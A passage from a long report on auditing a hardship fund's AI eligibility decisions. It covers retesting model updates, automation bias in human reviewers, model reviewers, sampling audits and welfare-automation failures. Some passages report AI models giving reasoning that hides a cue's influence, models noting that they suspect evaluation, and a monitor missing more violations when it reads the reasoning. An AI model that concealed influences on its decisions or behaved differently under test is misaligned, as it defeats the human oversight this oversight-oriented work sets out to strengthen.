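With T = 0.30 and R = 0.87, that gives the same 19 and 35 percent. The lower limit is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and the upper limit can't exceed 1. The two limits can move in opposite directions. After the third kind of training, the upper limit for one small model's score on logic problems rose by 12.5 points, while the lower limit fell by 6.2.

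The fund can't apply either method to a model it rents. It can only ask whether the provider does, and check the result.

### From agent tests to eligibility decisions

Most of the recent evidence comes from maths problems and agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. AISI's primer mentions financial services and includes ordinary mistakes in what is worth monitoring, but an eligibility decision is much shorter than an agent's task and involves few actions.

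Models' growing ability to reason without writing probably changes little for easy files, since older models could already compare an income with $2,500 that way. It matters more for the applicant with three jobs and fourteen deposits. Emmons and colleagues argue that models must write down the steps they need, but this applies to fewer files as models improve. A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing anything can probably add up the deposits the same way. The written sum may then have played no part in the decision, so the fund should have ordinary code do the addition.

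Control over reasoning may carry over rather well, because short text is easier to control. The fund's example refusal is about 60 words, far below the lengths in the table.

The closest match in OpenAI's tests is a set of health questions called Patient Opinion. An added cue shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its reasoning, even when long, gave what looked like an independent justification. An applicant's remark that "my caseworker thinks I don't qualify" could have the same effect. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the cue more often than its predecessor's did. The fund should therefore test the reasoning and the final text separately, since a new model can improve one and worsen the other.

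Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real coding work. The fund can reduce this problem by testing with copies of real applications, sent one per request with its normal prompt.

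### A retest for the hardship fund

The fund should run the retest whenever the provider's version name, the prompt or the effort setting changes, and before any real applicant gets a decision from the new setup. It should use the same cases each time, or it won't know whether a different result comes from the model or from the cases.

| Test | Fixed cases | Result that stops the change |
|---|---|---|
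| Correct decisions | 500 files, each decided by two caseworkers | More wrong decisions than under the original model, beyond chance |
| Paired cases | 2,000 files, each with a flat and a hostel address | The 95 percent interval for the gap extends past 2.5 points in either direction |
| Planted notes | 1,000 files that a caseworker has confirmed as eligible, without a note, with a colleague's opinion and with an earlier refusal | More refusals with no admission of the note than under the original model, beyond chance |

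Caseworkers need about 330 hours to decide and confirm these files, at ten minutes a file, but they only have to do this once unless the rules change. Each retest then takes 7,500 model runs, fewer than a month's applications. The fund could save some programming by adapting the public code from *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The code includes a filter for cases where random variation obscures the effect of a hint.

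The fund can use McNemar's test again for the first test. If the old and new models disagree on 20 of the 500 files, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the new one is wrong on at least 15 of them. The fund should always compare the new model with the original. If it compared each update only with the model before it and accepted a loss of 1 point each time, the fifth update could be 5 points worse than the original.

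The paired-case limit is a fixed number, because a new model shouldn't pass just by being as unfair as the old one. With about 140 flips in 2,000 pairs, the interval extends 1.2 points on either side of the measured gap, and a model with no real gap would pass about 98 percent of the time. With a limit of 1.5 points, the same model would fail more often than it passed, so a fund that wants a stricter limit needs more pairs. The fund's current model, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points, would fail, which is a reason to fix the current system now rather than relax the limit for its successor.

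The admission rate alone can be misleading in the planted-note test. Here are invented results for one of the notes, assuming that each model refuses 20 of the files without that note.

| | Original model | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the note | 150 | 60 | 170 |
| Refusals that admit its influence | 45 | 6 | 17 |
| Admission rate | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals with no admission | 105 | 54 | 153 |

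Both candidates' reasoning logs disclose the note's influence only 10 percent of the time. But the note changes candidate A's decisions much less often, so fewer applicants are refused for an undisclosed reason. The fund should accept A if it passes the other tests, and reject B.

Shorter reasoning or a lower admission rate need not block a model change on its own, but it should affect how staff use the log. With candidate A, they should treat the stated reasons as justifications to check against the file, and no longer use them to look for signs of outside influence.

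Sometimes a candidate will fail shortly before the provider withdraws the old model. The fund should negotiate a notice period long enough to test a second candidate. If none passes in time, it can switch to the least bad one and send the affected applications to staff. If hostel applicants were affected, staff would have about 250 more files a month, or 42 hours of work.

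## How recorded reasons help and mislead reviewers

When a caseworker reviews one of the model's decisions, the log can save time by pointing to the relevant document. It can also make a wrong decision look right. Expertise doesn't reliably protect reviewers from automation bias.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two medical studies in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their choices got worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to follow.

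The hardship fund's logged reasons are also short and easy to follow. How much they help a caseworker depends on what has gone wrong with the decision.

### A trial of four explanations for credit decisions

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, has published a much larger experiment, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 8,860 UK adults to one of four kinds of explanation for credit card decisions. The participants were members of the public, not loan officers. Each imagined being the applicant and chose whether to accept or challenge the lender's decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

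The four explanations were as follows.

- The data list contained everything the algorithm could have used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. It didn't indicate which items the algorithm had used.
- The factor list contained only the items the algorithm had used, with the importance of each and whether it made approval more or less likely.
- The combined version added the sources and averages to the factor list.
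- The last version also gave the exact rule. In an example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule accepts anyone with less than 0.5 debt collection accounts and less than 0.5 late payments in the past 24 months, which means none of either.

Everyone judged the same five cases in random order. The lender had correctly approved one applicant and correctly refused another. The other three refusals were wrong. In one, the algorithm had used a debt collection account that didn't appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it had relied entirely on debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit. In the last, it had left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

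The table gives the share of correct answers with the data list, and the change in percentage points with each of the other explanations.

| Case | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal that relied on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
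| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

In every group, more than 90 percent of participants caught the wrong data, the only error they could check directly. The factor list and the combined version made people slightly better at catching that error, but every explanation of the algorithm's logic made them worse at noticing that the logic was flawed.

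Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether it made sense. Another possible reason is that the data list put the applicant's large income next to the average for past applicants (about £43,000 in the annex's examples). The other explanations omitted income when the algorithm hadn't used it, so participants had to notice it in the applicant's profile.

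The two combined versions differed only in the rule, so the trial can isolate the rule's effect. Adding the rule lowered the share of correct answers from 71 to 59 percent when the algorithm had relied on one factor, and from 36 to 31 percent when it had ignored relevant facts. These results fit the researchers' suggestion well.

People also felt better equipped with the explanations that made them perform worse. With the data list, 72 percent felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, and the other explanations raised this by 4 to 6 points. The share who thought they had enough information was 62 percent with the data list and 12 to 16 points higher with the others. If the hardship fund asked its caseworkers which display they preferred, they might well choose one that made them miss more errors.

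This happened even though the explanations of the logic made participants 16 to 18 percentage points more likely to identify the most important factor. But only about a third of those who saw the rule understood that the algorithm merely flagged risky applications for manual review, compared with 46 percent of those who saw the data list.

These results don't transfer directly to a benefits office. Caseworkers are trained and don't judge cases from the applicant's position. The researchers also counted a refusal as wrong if it disagreed with their prediction of who would miss a payment, so a participant could reasonably accept a "wrong" refusal based on a recent debt. Every group received an explanation, so the trial can't show that people would do better without one.

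The fund's caseworkers have an advantage over the participants because they can compare the logic with published rules. The rules help them less when the model interprets a word like "unavoidable". Suppose the log contains the reason "the car repair was avoidable because the applicant lives near a bus route". A caseworker might check that the bus route exists and confirm the refusal without asking whether the fund's rules require applicants to take the bus.

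### Contradictions are easier to find than omissions

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how well people find errors in a model's written reasoning. They recruited 800 online workers and gave each a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had checked the original reasoning for errors, then planted an error in some of the texts by contradicting an earlier statement, inventing a detail, or removing an important premise or step.

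| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust in the model, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

The 15.5 percent for clean texts is the false alarm rate, because some readers report an error in any text. An omission raised reports only about 24 percentage points above that level, while a contradiction raised them more than 50. Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice an omission they have to know what the text should include.

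Readers who missed a planted error trusted the model almost as much (3.12 on average) as readers of texts without planted errors (3.23). Among readers who found the error, the average trust rating was 1.99. When the error was an omission, readers missed it and also reported strong agreement or trust in 27.5 percent of trials, about twice the rate for the other types of error.

Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. When the reasoning contained phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5 percent reported one, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 50.4 percent for cautious wording. These averages are so low that they must include the texts without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. Trust hardly changed with the wording. The fund could use ordinary code to hide confident phrases from the caseworker while keeping the original text in the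 log.

Omissions matter most for a reasoning log because an unmentioned factor is an omission. It is also harder to find than the omissions in this study, where Park and colleagues left a gap in the argument by removing steps it needed. The refusal of the applicant in the shelter has no such gap, since the missing document is enough to justify it, so a careful caseworker could study that entry and find nothing wrong.

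Even the study's detection rate would be of little use in practice. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 log entries omit something that mattered. Readers as accurate as those in the study would flag about 20 of those 50, along with about 147 of the other 950. Only 12 percent of the flagged entries would have an omission, and the fund would still miss the other 30 entries with omissions.

Caseworkers should be better than the study's participants at finding a document the model overlooked, because they have the file and know what to look for. The participants were judging moral questions without clear answers, and some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

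### Language models as reviewers

The fund could use a second model to check the first one's decisions. When Park and colleagues gave their error-finding task to six models, omissions were again the hardest errors to find. The models caught 30 to 68 percent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 percent of contradictions.

The instructions made a large difference. The detection rate for omissions was 31 percent with a general request to find errors. Describing the types of error raised it to 79 percent, while the false alarm rate stayed at 20 percent. Asking specifically about omissions raised detection to 90 percent but also raised the false alarm rate to 50 percent. If the fund used this last prompt on 10,000 sound decisions, it would send 5,000 of them to staff unnecessarily.

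*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an account of careful checking makes a reviewing model too lenient. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations against requirements such as a low price and good service. Each restaurant either met every requirement or failed one, and when it failed, the evidence included a customer review that revealed the failure. Some recommendations came with an account of how an assistant had checked each requirement, while others had none. In the most detailed version of the account, the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the requirement that the restaurant failed.

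The reviewing models rejected at least 99 percent of the wrong recommendations on average, however detailed the account was, but three of them rejected more of the correct ones. The table also includes a version in which each customer review named the restaurant it described.

| Correct recommendations rejected | Qwen3-Next 80B | MiniMax M2.5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No account of checking | 58% | 53% | 37% |
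| Most detailed account | 96% | 75% | 58% |
| No account, reviews labelled | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| Most detailed account, reviews labelled | 65% | 54% | 30% |

The rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less. Without labels, they rose from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent, and these increases could be due to chance. All five models were tested on only 19 tasks, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

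A reviewer that rejects more decisions will catch more errors even if it is no better at recognising them. Signal detection theory separates these two things. Let H be the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer rejects and F the share of correct decisions it rejects. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

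criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the reviewer distinguishes right from wrong decisions better, and a lower c means that it rejects more readily. Suppose one reviewer rejects 90 percent of the fund's wrong decisions and 20 percent of its correct ones. Its d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and its c is −0.22. A second reviewer rejects 97 percent of the wrong decisions and 40 percent of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 2.13 and a c of −0.81. Because the two d′ values are nearly equal, the second reviewer catches more errors only because it rejects more readily.

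In the restaurant study, the most detailed account moved the average c from −0.94 to −1.58, while d′ changed little. Across all five models, without labels, the share of wrong recommendations accepted fell from 1.4 percent to zero, while the share of correct ones rejected rose from 39 to 60 percent. If 500 of the fund's 10,000 monthly decisions were wrong, the same change would catch 7 more errors and send about 2,000 more correct decisions to staff. At ten minutes each, staff would spend more than 330 hours on those correct decisions.

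Seeing a model's reasoning can also cause a reviewer to miss more violations. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the record of actions, but 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning.

The fund therefore can't assume that a reviewing model will do better with more to read. It should test the model on decisions that caseworkers have already classified as right or wrong, once with the logged reasons and once without, and measure H and F each time. If the reasons don't help, the fund can leave them out of what the model reads.

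### The EDPS's list of mistaken assumptions

Involving a person can satisfy part of the law on oversight without improving any decisions. The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken, five of which are especially relevant to the hardship fund.

| Mistaken assumption | The EDPS's example | What the fund should do |
|---|---|---|
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, had the final say but often followed a tool's predictions about reoffending | Avoid treating a click on "confirm" as proof that a caseworker decided |
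| Staff can override the system | Polish job advisers had too much work to review an algorithm's classifications properly, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes | Let caseworkers reverse a decision without a manager's permission |
| Staff will put the applicant's interests first | Targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme favoured issuing many debt notices over getting them right | Avoid rewarding caseworkers for the number of files they clear |
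| Staff can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments | Correct a known bias in the system instead of relying on caseworkers to catch it |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians made worse choices when a simple explanation accompanied a wrong recommendation | Measure how caseworkers perform with and without the logged reasons |

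The EDPS nevertheless recommends that systems explain their decisions, which may seem inconsistent with the last row. It is concerned that explanations usually describe how a system handles routine cases and may not reveal when the system can't handle an unusual one. A coherent explanation can then make the system look more reliable than it is. The fund should still record reasons, but it has to decide when a caseworker sees them and what appears beside them.

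### Deciding before seeing the model's reasons

One remedy is to show caseworkers the model's decision and reasons only after they have recorded their own decision from the file. The EDPS cites research on AI-assisted radiology and concludes that this order can reduce automation bias. That evidence comes from medicine, and neither the FCA trial nor Park and colleagues' study tested the method. Its rationale is still clear, because the model's reasons can't influence a decision that the caseworker has already recorded.

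The method also shows whether the reasons help. Suppose caseworkers decide 200 files this way and first disagree with the model on 30. After reading its reasons, they change their minds on 18. A second caseworker then decides those 18 files without seeing the model's decision or the first caseworker's, and agrees with the model on 12. The reasons appear to have corrected 12 mistakes and introduced 6. If the second caseworker had agreed with the model on only 5, the fund would have good grounds to stop showing the reasons. This comparison is possible only if the log keeps the caseworker's first decision as well as the final one.

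The fund should review approvals as well as refusals. In cases like the shelter example, a caseworker who reviews only refusals will agree with the model every time, since the document really is missing. A caseworker who independently decides a similar file, also missing the document, from someone in a private flat will refuse it, whereas the model approved it. Several such disagreements would suggest that the model is waiving the document rule for some people.

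Reviews take longer when caseworkers must read the whole file before the log, because they can't use the log as a shortcut. The fund could require this order for a selection of files and for every appeal, and let caseworkers see the reasons immediately in simple cases where a check takes seconds.

### Making each reason easy to check

In the FCA trial, participants could find the incorrect data by comparing two numbers, and nearly all of them did. The fund can make more of its checks that simple. If the model records a monthly income of $1,350, the caseworker's screen can show that figure next to the deposits it came from. If the model finds no loss of income, the screen can list the deposits for each of the past three months, so a drop would be obvious.

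The EDPS also cites research by Vasconcelos and colleagues as evidence that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. People valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple, and they had an incentive such as money. This is consistent with the antidepressant study, because an explanation can be simple to read and still be hard to check. The fund should aim for reasons that are easy to check.

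Linking each reason to its evidence is a related improvement. When the customer reviews in Chen and colleagues' study had no restaurant names, the stated reason for about 60 percent of the wrong rejections was that the restaurant being reviewed could not be identified. Adding the names eliminated this reason and, at the most detailed level of checking, reduced wrong rejections by 21 to 32 points in the three models most prone to them.

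The study didn't test people, but a caseworker with three bank statements and two bills can easily mix them up too. Each logged reason should therefore name the document, page and date, and link to that page.

Even with labels, the three models rejected more correct recommendations as the account of checking grew longer. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the models treated a requirement as failed because no review positively confirmed it. The fund could let its reviewing model give "not confirmed" as a separate answer and send those files to a caseworker. It could also remove claims such as "I verified every document" before the review, since they contain no evidence. Chen and colleagues recommend removing or shortening accounts of checking for models that perform worse with them, though they haven't tested how well this works.

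Factors that the recorded reasons leave out are the hardest to detect, but the fund can test for ones it already suspects. For each file under review, it could run the model five times with the address and five times without it. The caseworker would see, for example, that the model refused the application all five times with a hostel address but only once without it. Ten extra runs for each of 500 files would add 5,000 runs a month, half as many as the fund's ordinary applications. Results from five runs of each version can differ by chance, so a gap this large is a reason to investigate the file, but a small one means little.

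### Giving reviewers time and authority

A good display won't help caseworkers who have no time to use it. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made people less likely to look for information that contradicted the computer. At ten minutes a file, a caseworker can review 42 files in seven hours. If a manager expects 100, each file gets about four minutes, and the easiest way to keep up is to confirm the automated decision.

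Most of the EDPS's evidence on authority comes from schemes that failed, such as the Polish and Australian ones, where several things went wrong together. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

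Even with full authority to reverse decisions, the fund's caseworkers might therefore reverse few of them if they believed their managers wanted to save money. The fund should tell caseworkers in writing that a wrong refusal is as serious as a wrong payment, and managers should follow this principle when a caseworker's reversals raise the month's costs.

A second caseworker can catch some of the first one's mistakes. The EDPS distinguishes between checking a colleague's decision and deciding the same file independently. Checking takes less effort, but the second caseworker can trust the colleague too much, just as people with automation bias trust a machine too much. For a disputed refusal, an independent decision is worth the extra ten minutes.

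### Checking the reviewers with planted errors

A high rate of agreement with a model is hard to interpret. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. That could mean that the system was usually right or that officers rarely questioned it.

Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff examine. The software then shows staff whether they spotted the threat. The EDPS recommends this kind of exercise because people become less attentive when real errors are rare. It also cites research in which seeing a system fail during training reduced automation bias.

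The hardship fund could add files with known mistakes to its caseworkers' queue, each with a convincing reason attached. One might have a misread date, another a pay slip the model overlooked, and a third an approval without the required document. Caseworkers should know that the fund plants files, but not which ones, and the software must stop these files from triggering a real letter or payment. If caseworkers catch nearly all the misread dates but miss most of the overlooked pay slips, the fund can change the screen to list every attachment.

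The fund can't use planted files to test whether a caseworker would notice the effect of a hostel address, because a single refused file contains no sign of it. The fund has to compare decisions across many files to detect that effect.

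## Auditing decisions in bulk and correcting errors

A bulk audit compares many decisions, so it can find differences in treatment that no single file shows. For example, a caseworker who reads refused claims from people in hostels one by one may find that every claim lacked a required document, but never learn that the model approved claims from people in private flats who lacked the same document. A bulk audit can also estimate how common ordinary mistakes are.

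In a similar case in autumn 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended child benefit for about 23,800 people because flight records suggested they had moved abroad. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee that 826 of them lived in Northern Ireland and 744 of those (90 percent) were eligible after all. In the rest of the UK, the share was about 60 percent.

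Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out and come home through Ireland, across the land border. An officer who opened one of these files would see a flight out but no flight back. A count of the files by region would have shown that flight records were unreliable for the whole group.

### Sampling approvals and refusals

The auditor should choose files at random, because nobody can tell how common an error is from files that staff have flagged as odd. Wrong approvals cost the fund money and wrong refusals cost applicants money, so the auditor should sample approvals and refusals separately to estimate how often each error happens.

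Small groups also need their own samples. Only about 250 of the 10,000 monthly applicants live in hostels. Suppose the auditor finds 12 approvals without the required document, none of them for hostel applicants. This is weak evidence that the model waives the rule only for other people, because even if 2.5 percent of such approvals went to people in hostels, a random set of 12 would include none of them about 74 percent of the time (0.975¹² ≈ 0.74). The auditor has to draw extra files from hostel applicants before concluding anything about them.

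### How many files to read

Let p be the share of decisions that contain an error and d the chance that a reviewer notices it. One random file reveals the error with probability p × d, so the chance that n files reveal nothing is (1 − p × d)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one example, the fund needs that number to be 0.05 or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × d)

If 2 percent of decisions contain an error and reviewers always notice it, they need to read 149 randomly chosen files to have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. If they notice it 40 percent of the time, which is about how often readers noticed omissions in Park and colleagues' study, they need to read 373.

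| Share of decisions with the error | Reviewers always notice | Notice 80% of the time | Notice 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 files | 74 | 149 |
| 2% | 149 files | 186 | 373 |
| 1% | 299 files | 373 | 748 |

To find an error, it is more efficient to give a single reader more files, or better evidence to check them against, than to have two people read each file. Two independent readers who each notice 40 percent of errors would together notice 64 percent, so the fund would need 233 files. But that means 466 readings, compared with 373 for one reader.

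Reading 373 approvals and 373 refusals at ten minutes each takes about 124 hours. Here are some invented results.

| | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the month | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Files read | 373 | 373 |
| Errors found | 3 | 9 |
| Estimated wrong decisions, if reviewers notice 40% | 131 | 211 |
| 95 percent range | about 30 to 380 | about 100 to 400 |
| Estimated amount at $600 each | $78,600 | $126,600 |

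For refusals, the estimate is 9/373 divided by 0.4 and multiplied by 3,500. The two estimates add up to 342 wrong decisions, or 3.4 percent. Pooling the samples first would raise this to 4.0 percent, because refusals are half of the files read but only 35 percent of the decisions.

The ranges are wide because a sample large enough to find an error may be much too small to estimate the error rate. Estimating a 2 percent error rate to within 1 point would take about 750 files if reviewers caught every error, and about 1,900 if they caught 40 percent. The fund could collect that many files over several months, as long as it didn't change the model during that time.

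The auditor can estimate d by planting files with known errors. If reviewers catch 20 of 50, the best estimate is 40 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 28 percent, in which case the fund would need roughly 540 files instead of 373. The planted errors should be of the same kinds as the real ones.

For a factor like the hostel address, d is close to zero, and no sample size makes up for that. The fund has to compare groups and then confirm any difference with a paired-case test.

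### Checking facts and counting reasons

An auditor who compares the stated reasons only with the extracted facts in the log will miss errors in those facts. The fund should therefore check some of the sampled files against a source that the model didn't use. It could ask an employer whether someone lost shifts, or ask the applicant whether the log describes their situation correctly. These checks are slow, but they can raise the share of errors that reviewers notice. If reviewers notice 80 percent of errors instead of 40, the required sample shrinks from 373 files to 186.

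Outside sources contain mistakes too. HMRC's travel data came from information airlines collect before departure, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left the country. When two sources disagree, the auditor should investigate the case rather than assume the outside source is right.

Counting the stated reasons takes much less work because software can do it for every decision. Suppose "document requirement not met" accounts for 40 percent of 3,500 refusals one month. Chance alone would rarely move that share by more than about 2.3 percentage points by the next month. A jump to 48 percent could mean that the provider has changed the model, a scanner has broken, or more people are applying without documents. The log should include the dates of any system changes so the auditor can see whether one came just before the jump.

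Counts by group are harder to interpret. People in hostels may lack documents more often, so a higher refusal rate among them doesn't prove bias. A fairer comparison uses only the files without the document and compares the model's approval rates across groups. The auditor will need the sampled approvals for this, since a missing document may not appear in the log when the model approved payment anyway.

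The fund should also run invented applications with known correct answers through the system, because these can reveal errors in the system's own rules. In Australia, agencies automatically cancelled job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024 without the oversight that the law required, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. Parliament had amended the law, but the agencies had not updated the computer systems to match. An auditor who checked the decisions against the system's rules could have found them all consistent, but a few test cases based on the amended law could have exposed the problem.

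### What appeals leave out

People who receive money by mistake don't appeal. Many people whom the fund wrongly refuses don't appeal either, because they miss the deadline, don't understand the reason or assume the decision is final.

Suppose 210 of the fund's 3,500 refusals are wrong. If 10 percent of the wrongly refused applicants appeal, along with 2 percent of those correctly refused, there will be 21 justified appeals and 66 unjustified ones. If the appeal body decides them all correctly, 24 percent of appeals will succeed, though only 6 percent of refusals are wrong.

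Now suppose the fund's letters become vaguer, and only 6 of the 210 appeal. The success rate falls to about 8 percent. A manager who looked only at appeals would think the decisions had improved, when the only change was that fewer people could tell something was wrong.

Successful appeals are still a good way to find similar errors. If one succeeds because the model misread a rotated scan, the auditor can search the log for other rotated scans. The fund should also record late appeals and telephone calls, since some come from people who are not counted in the appeal figures.

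### Michigan's MiDAS fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in late 2013 to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reported that the state had designed the system to run without human intervention. Government Technology reported that fraud penalties were four times the amount in question and that the agency collected by taking money from wages and tax refunds.

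In February 2016, a state audit found that appeals had upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings against people claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The article also reports that people who had not received proper notice could not appeal in time. In a second audit that April, state auditors called on the unemployment agency to explain its accusations better (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

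Then, in December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by mid-2015, and that the state had reviewed some of them and found 93 percent wrong. The appeals had therefore given a fairly accurate idea of how bad the decisions were, because nearly all of them were bad, but they could not show how many people the agency had wrongly accused. The 93 percent figure can't simply be applied to all 53,633 cases either, since the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest.

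Officials stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. Government Technology reports that, judging by the agency's records, they should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year earlier. The public learned the error rate 16 months after the August 2015 change. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece that covers MiDAS and similar systems, argues that such errors come to light years late and through lawsuits.

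### The child benefit suspensions

HMRC's errors emerged within about two months. The main account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the auditors that it didn't use automated decision-making. Software matched claimants with travel records, and staff then suspended payments and asked people to prove they lived in the UK.

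In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for evidence that a claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 13 percent of the matches. HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, because it was relying on temporary staff and considered the check too complicated for them.

The change raised the share of eligible people among those whose payments were suspended, from about 39 percent in the pilot to about 61 percent in the expansion. When HMRC restored a simpler payroll check in the autumn, it cleared 5,327 people, or 22 percent of those suspended. HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September. If those were typical, checking payroll records for a random 100 of them would have found about 22 people who seemed to be working in the UK.

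Another warning was the rise in calls from claimants, from 4 percent of active enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13 percent two weeks later. From 6 October, HMRC suspended roughly 14,200 more people. It recognised the problem around mid-October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of that month. The signal was less clear at the time than it is in hindsight, because the figure had also reached 10 percent in August, when there were few cases. Complaints about child benefit as a whole didn't rise, so an auditor who followed only complaints would have seen nothing unusual.

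HMRC's pilot used 12 months of travel data, but the expansion used five years, which HMRC hadn't planned. Staff didn't notice until after the launch because they were looking at the overall share of claimants with a match, which stayed about the same. If they had logged the date range of the data as an input, they could have caught the change before suspending anyone.

The results also varied widely depending on when HMRC counted them. According to Marks, only 8 percent of the cases closed by November 2025 were ineligible, compared with 41 percent by February 2026. Staff had closed many of the eligible cases first. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that in January, HMRC deemed the remaining 5,600 people, who had not responded, to have left the country. Later appeals and reconsiderations helped bring the figure down to 39 percent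 by July.

Some of that 39 percent may be eligible claimants who never saw or answered the letter. HMRC probably also cleared some people who weren't eligible, because it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It could reduce the uncertainty by tracing a random sample of the people who didn't respond and checking documents for a sample of those it cleared by phone.

Even the past totals are hard to reconcile. A minister said HMRC had confirmed 14,994 people as eligible by 30 November 2025, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*. Marks' later table gives 10,800 for November. The National Audit Office says HMRC couldn't say how long it took on average to restore payments, or how many people had received a 14-page form instead of a shorter one. The fund can avoid these problems by logging the date of every change in a case's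 status and the version of every letter, so that anyone can recalculate an old total.

### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

In Australia, assessors interview older people who need help at home and enter their answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which has been mandatory since November 2025. Algorithms then set each person's funding level and priority. A difference of one level can change a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

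Officials called assessment delegates formally decide each person's level. But an internal email in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) explains that they must follow the methods set by the rules. Lauren Liao, who writes for an aged-care guide, says early guidance had promised assessors a way to override the result, but the department removed it before the launch.

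When staff can override a system, the log records their disagreements as they work. The fund could see, for example, that caseworkers reverse 2 percent of most kinds of refusal but 15 percent of those that involve medical bills. If staff can't override the system, this evidence is lost unless there is a separate place to record it. Even an operator that forbids overrides to keep decisions uniform should let staff record that they disagree and why, and should count these entries every month.

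iTnews reports that the Australian department received 834 requests for internal review. That number doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because most people never request a review, and those who do often don't know how the tool reached its result. A reviewer who has to apply the same method can find a wrong answer on the form but may be unable to correct a flaw in the method.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the department had run the system unreasonably. The department pointed to 22,000 trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the ombudsman replied that these had involved earlier versions of the tool and of the law. The ombudsman didn't measure how often the results were wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*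 (2026) reports that the department had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults.

Almost a year after the launch, the public knew that many people objected to their results but not how many results were wrong, which appeals can't show. The department could ask experienced assessors to classify a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, then compare their classifications with the tool's. Assessors would sometimes disagree with each other, so two of them should classify each person independently. The government has announced an independent review, due in the first half of 2027.

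### Disclosure and gaming

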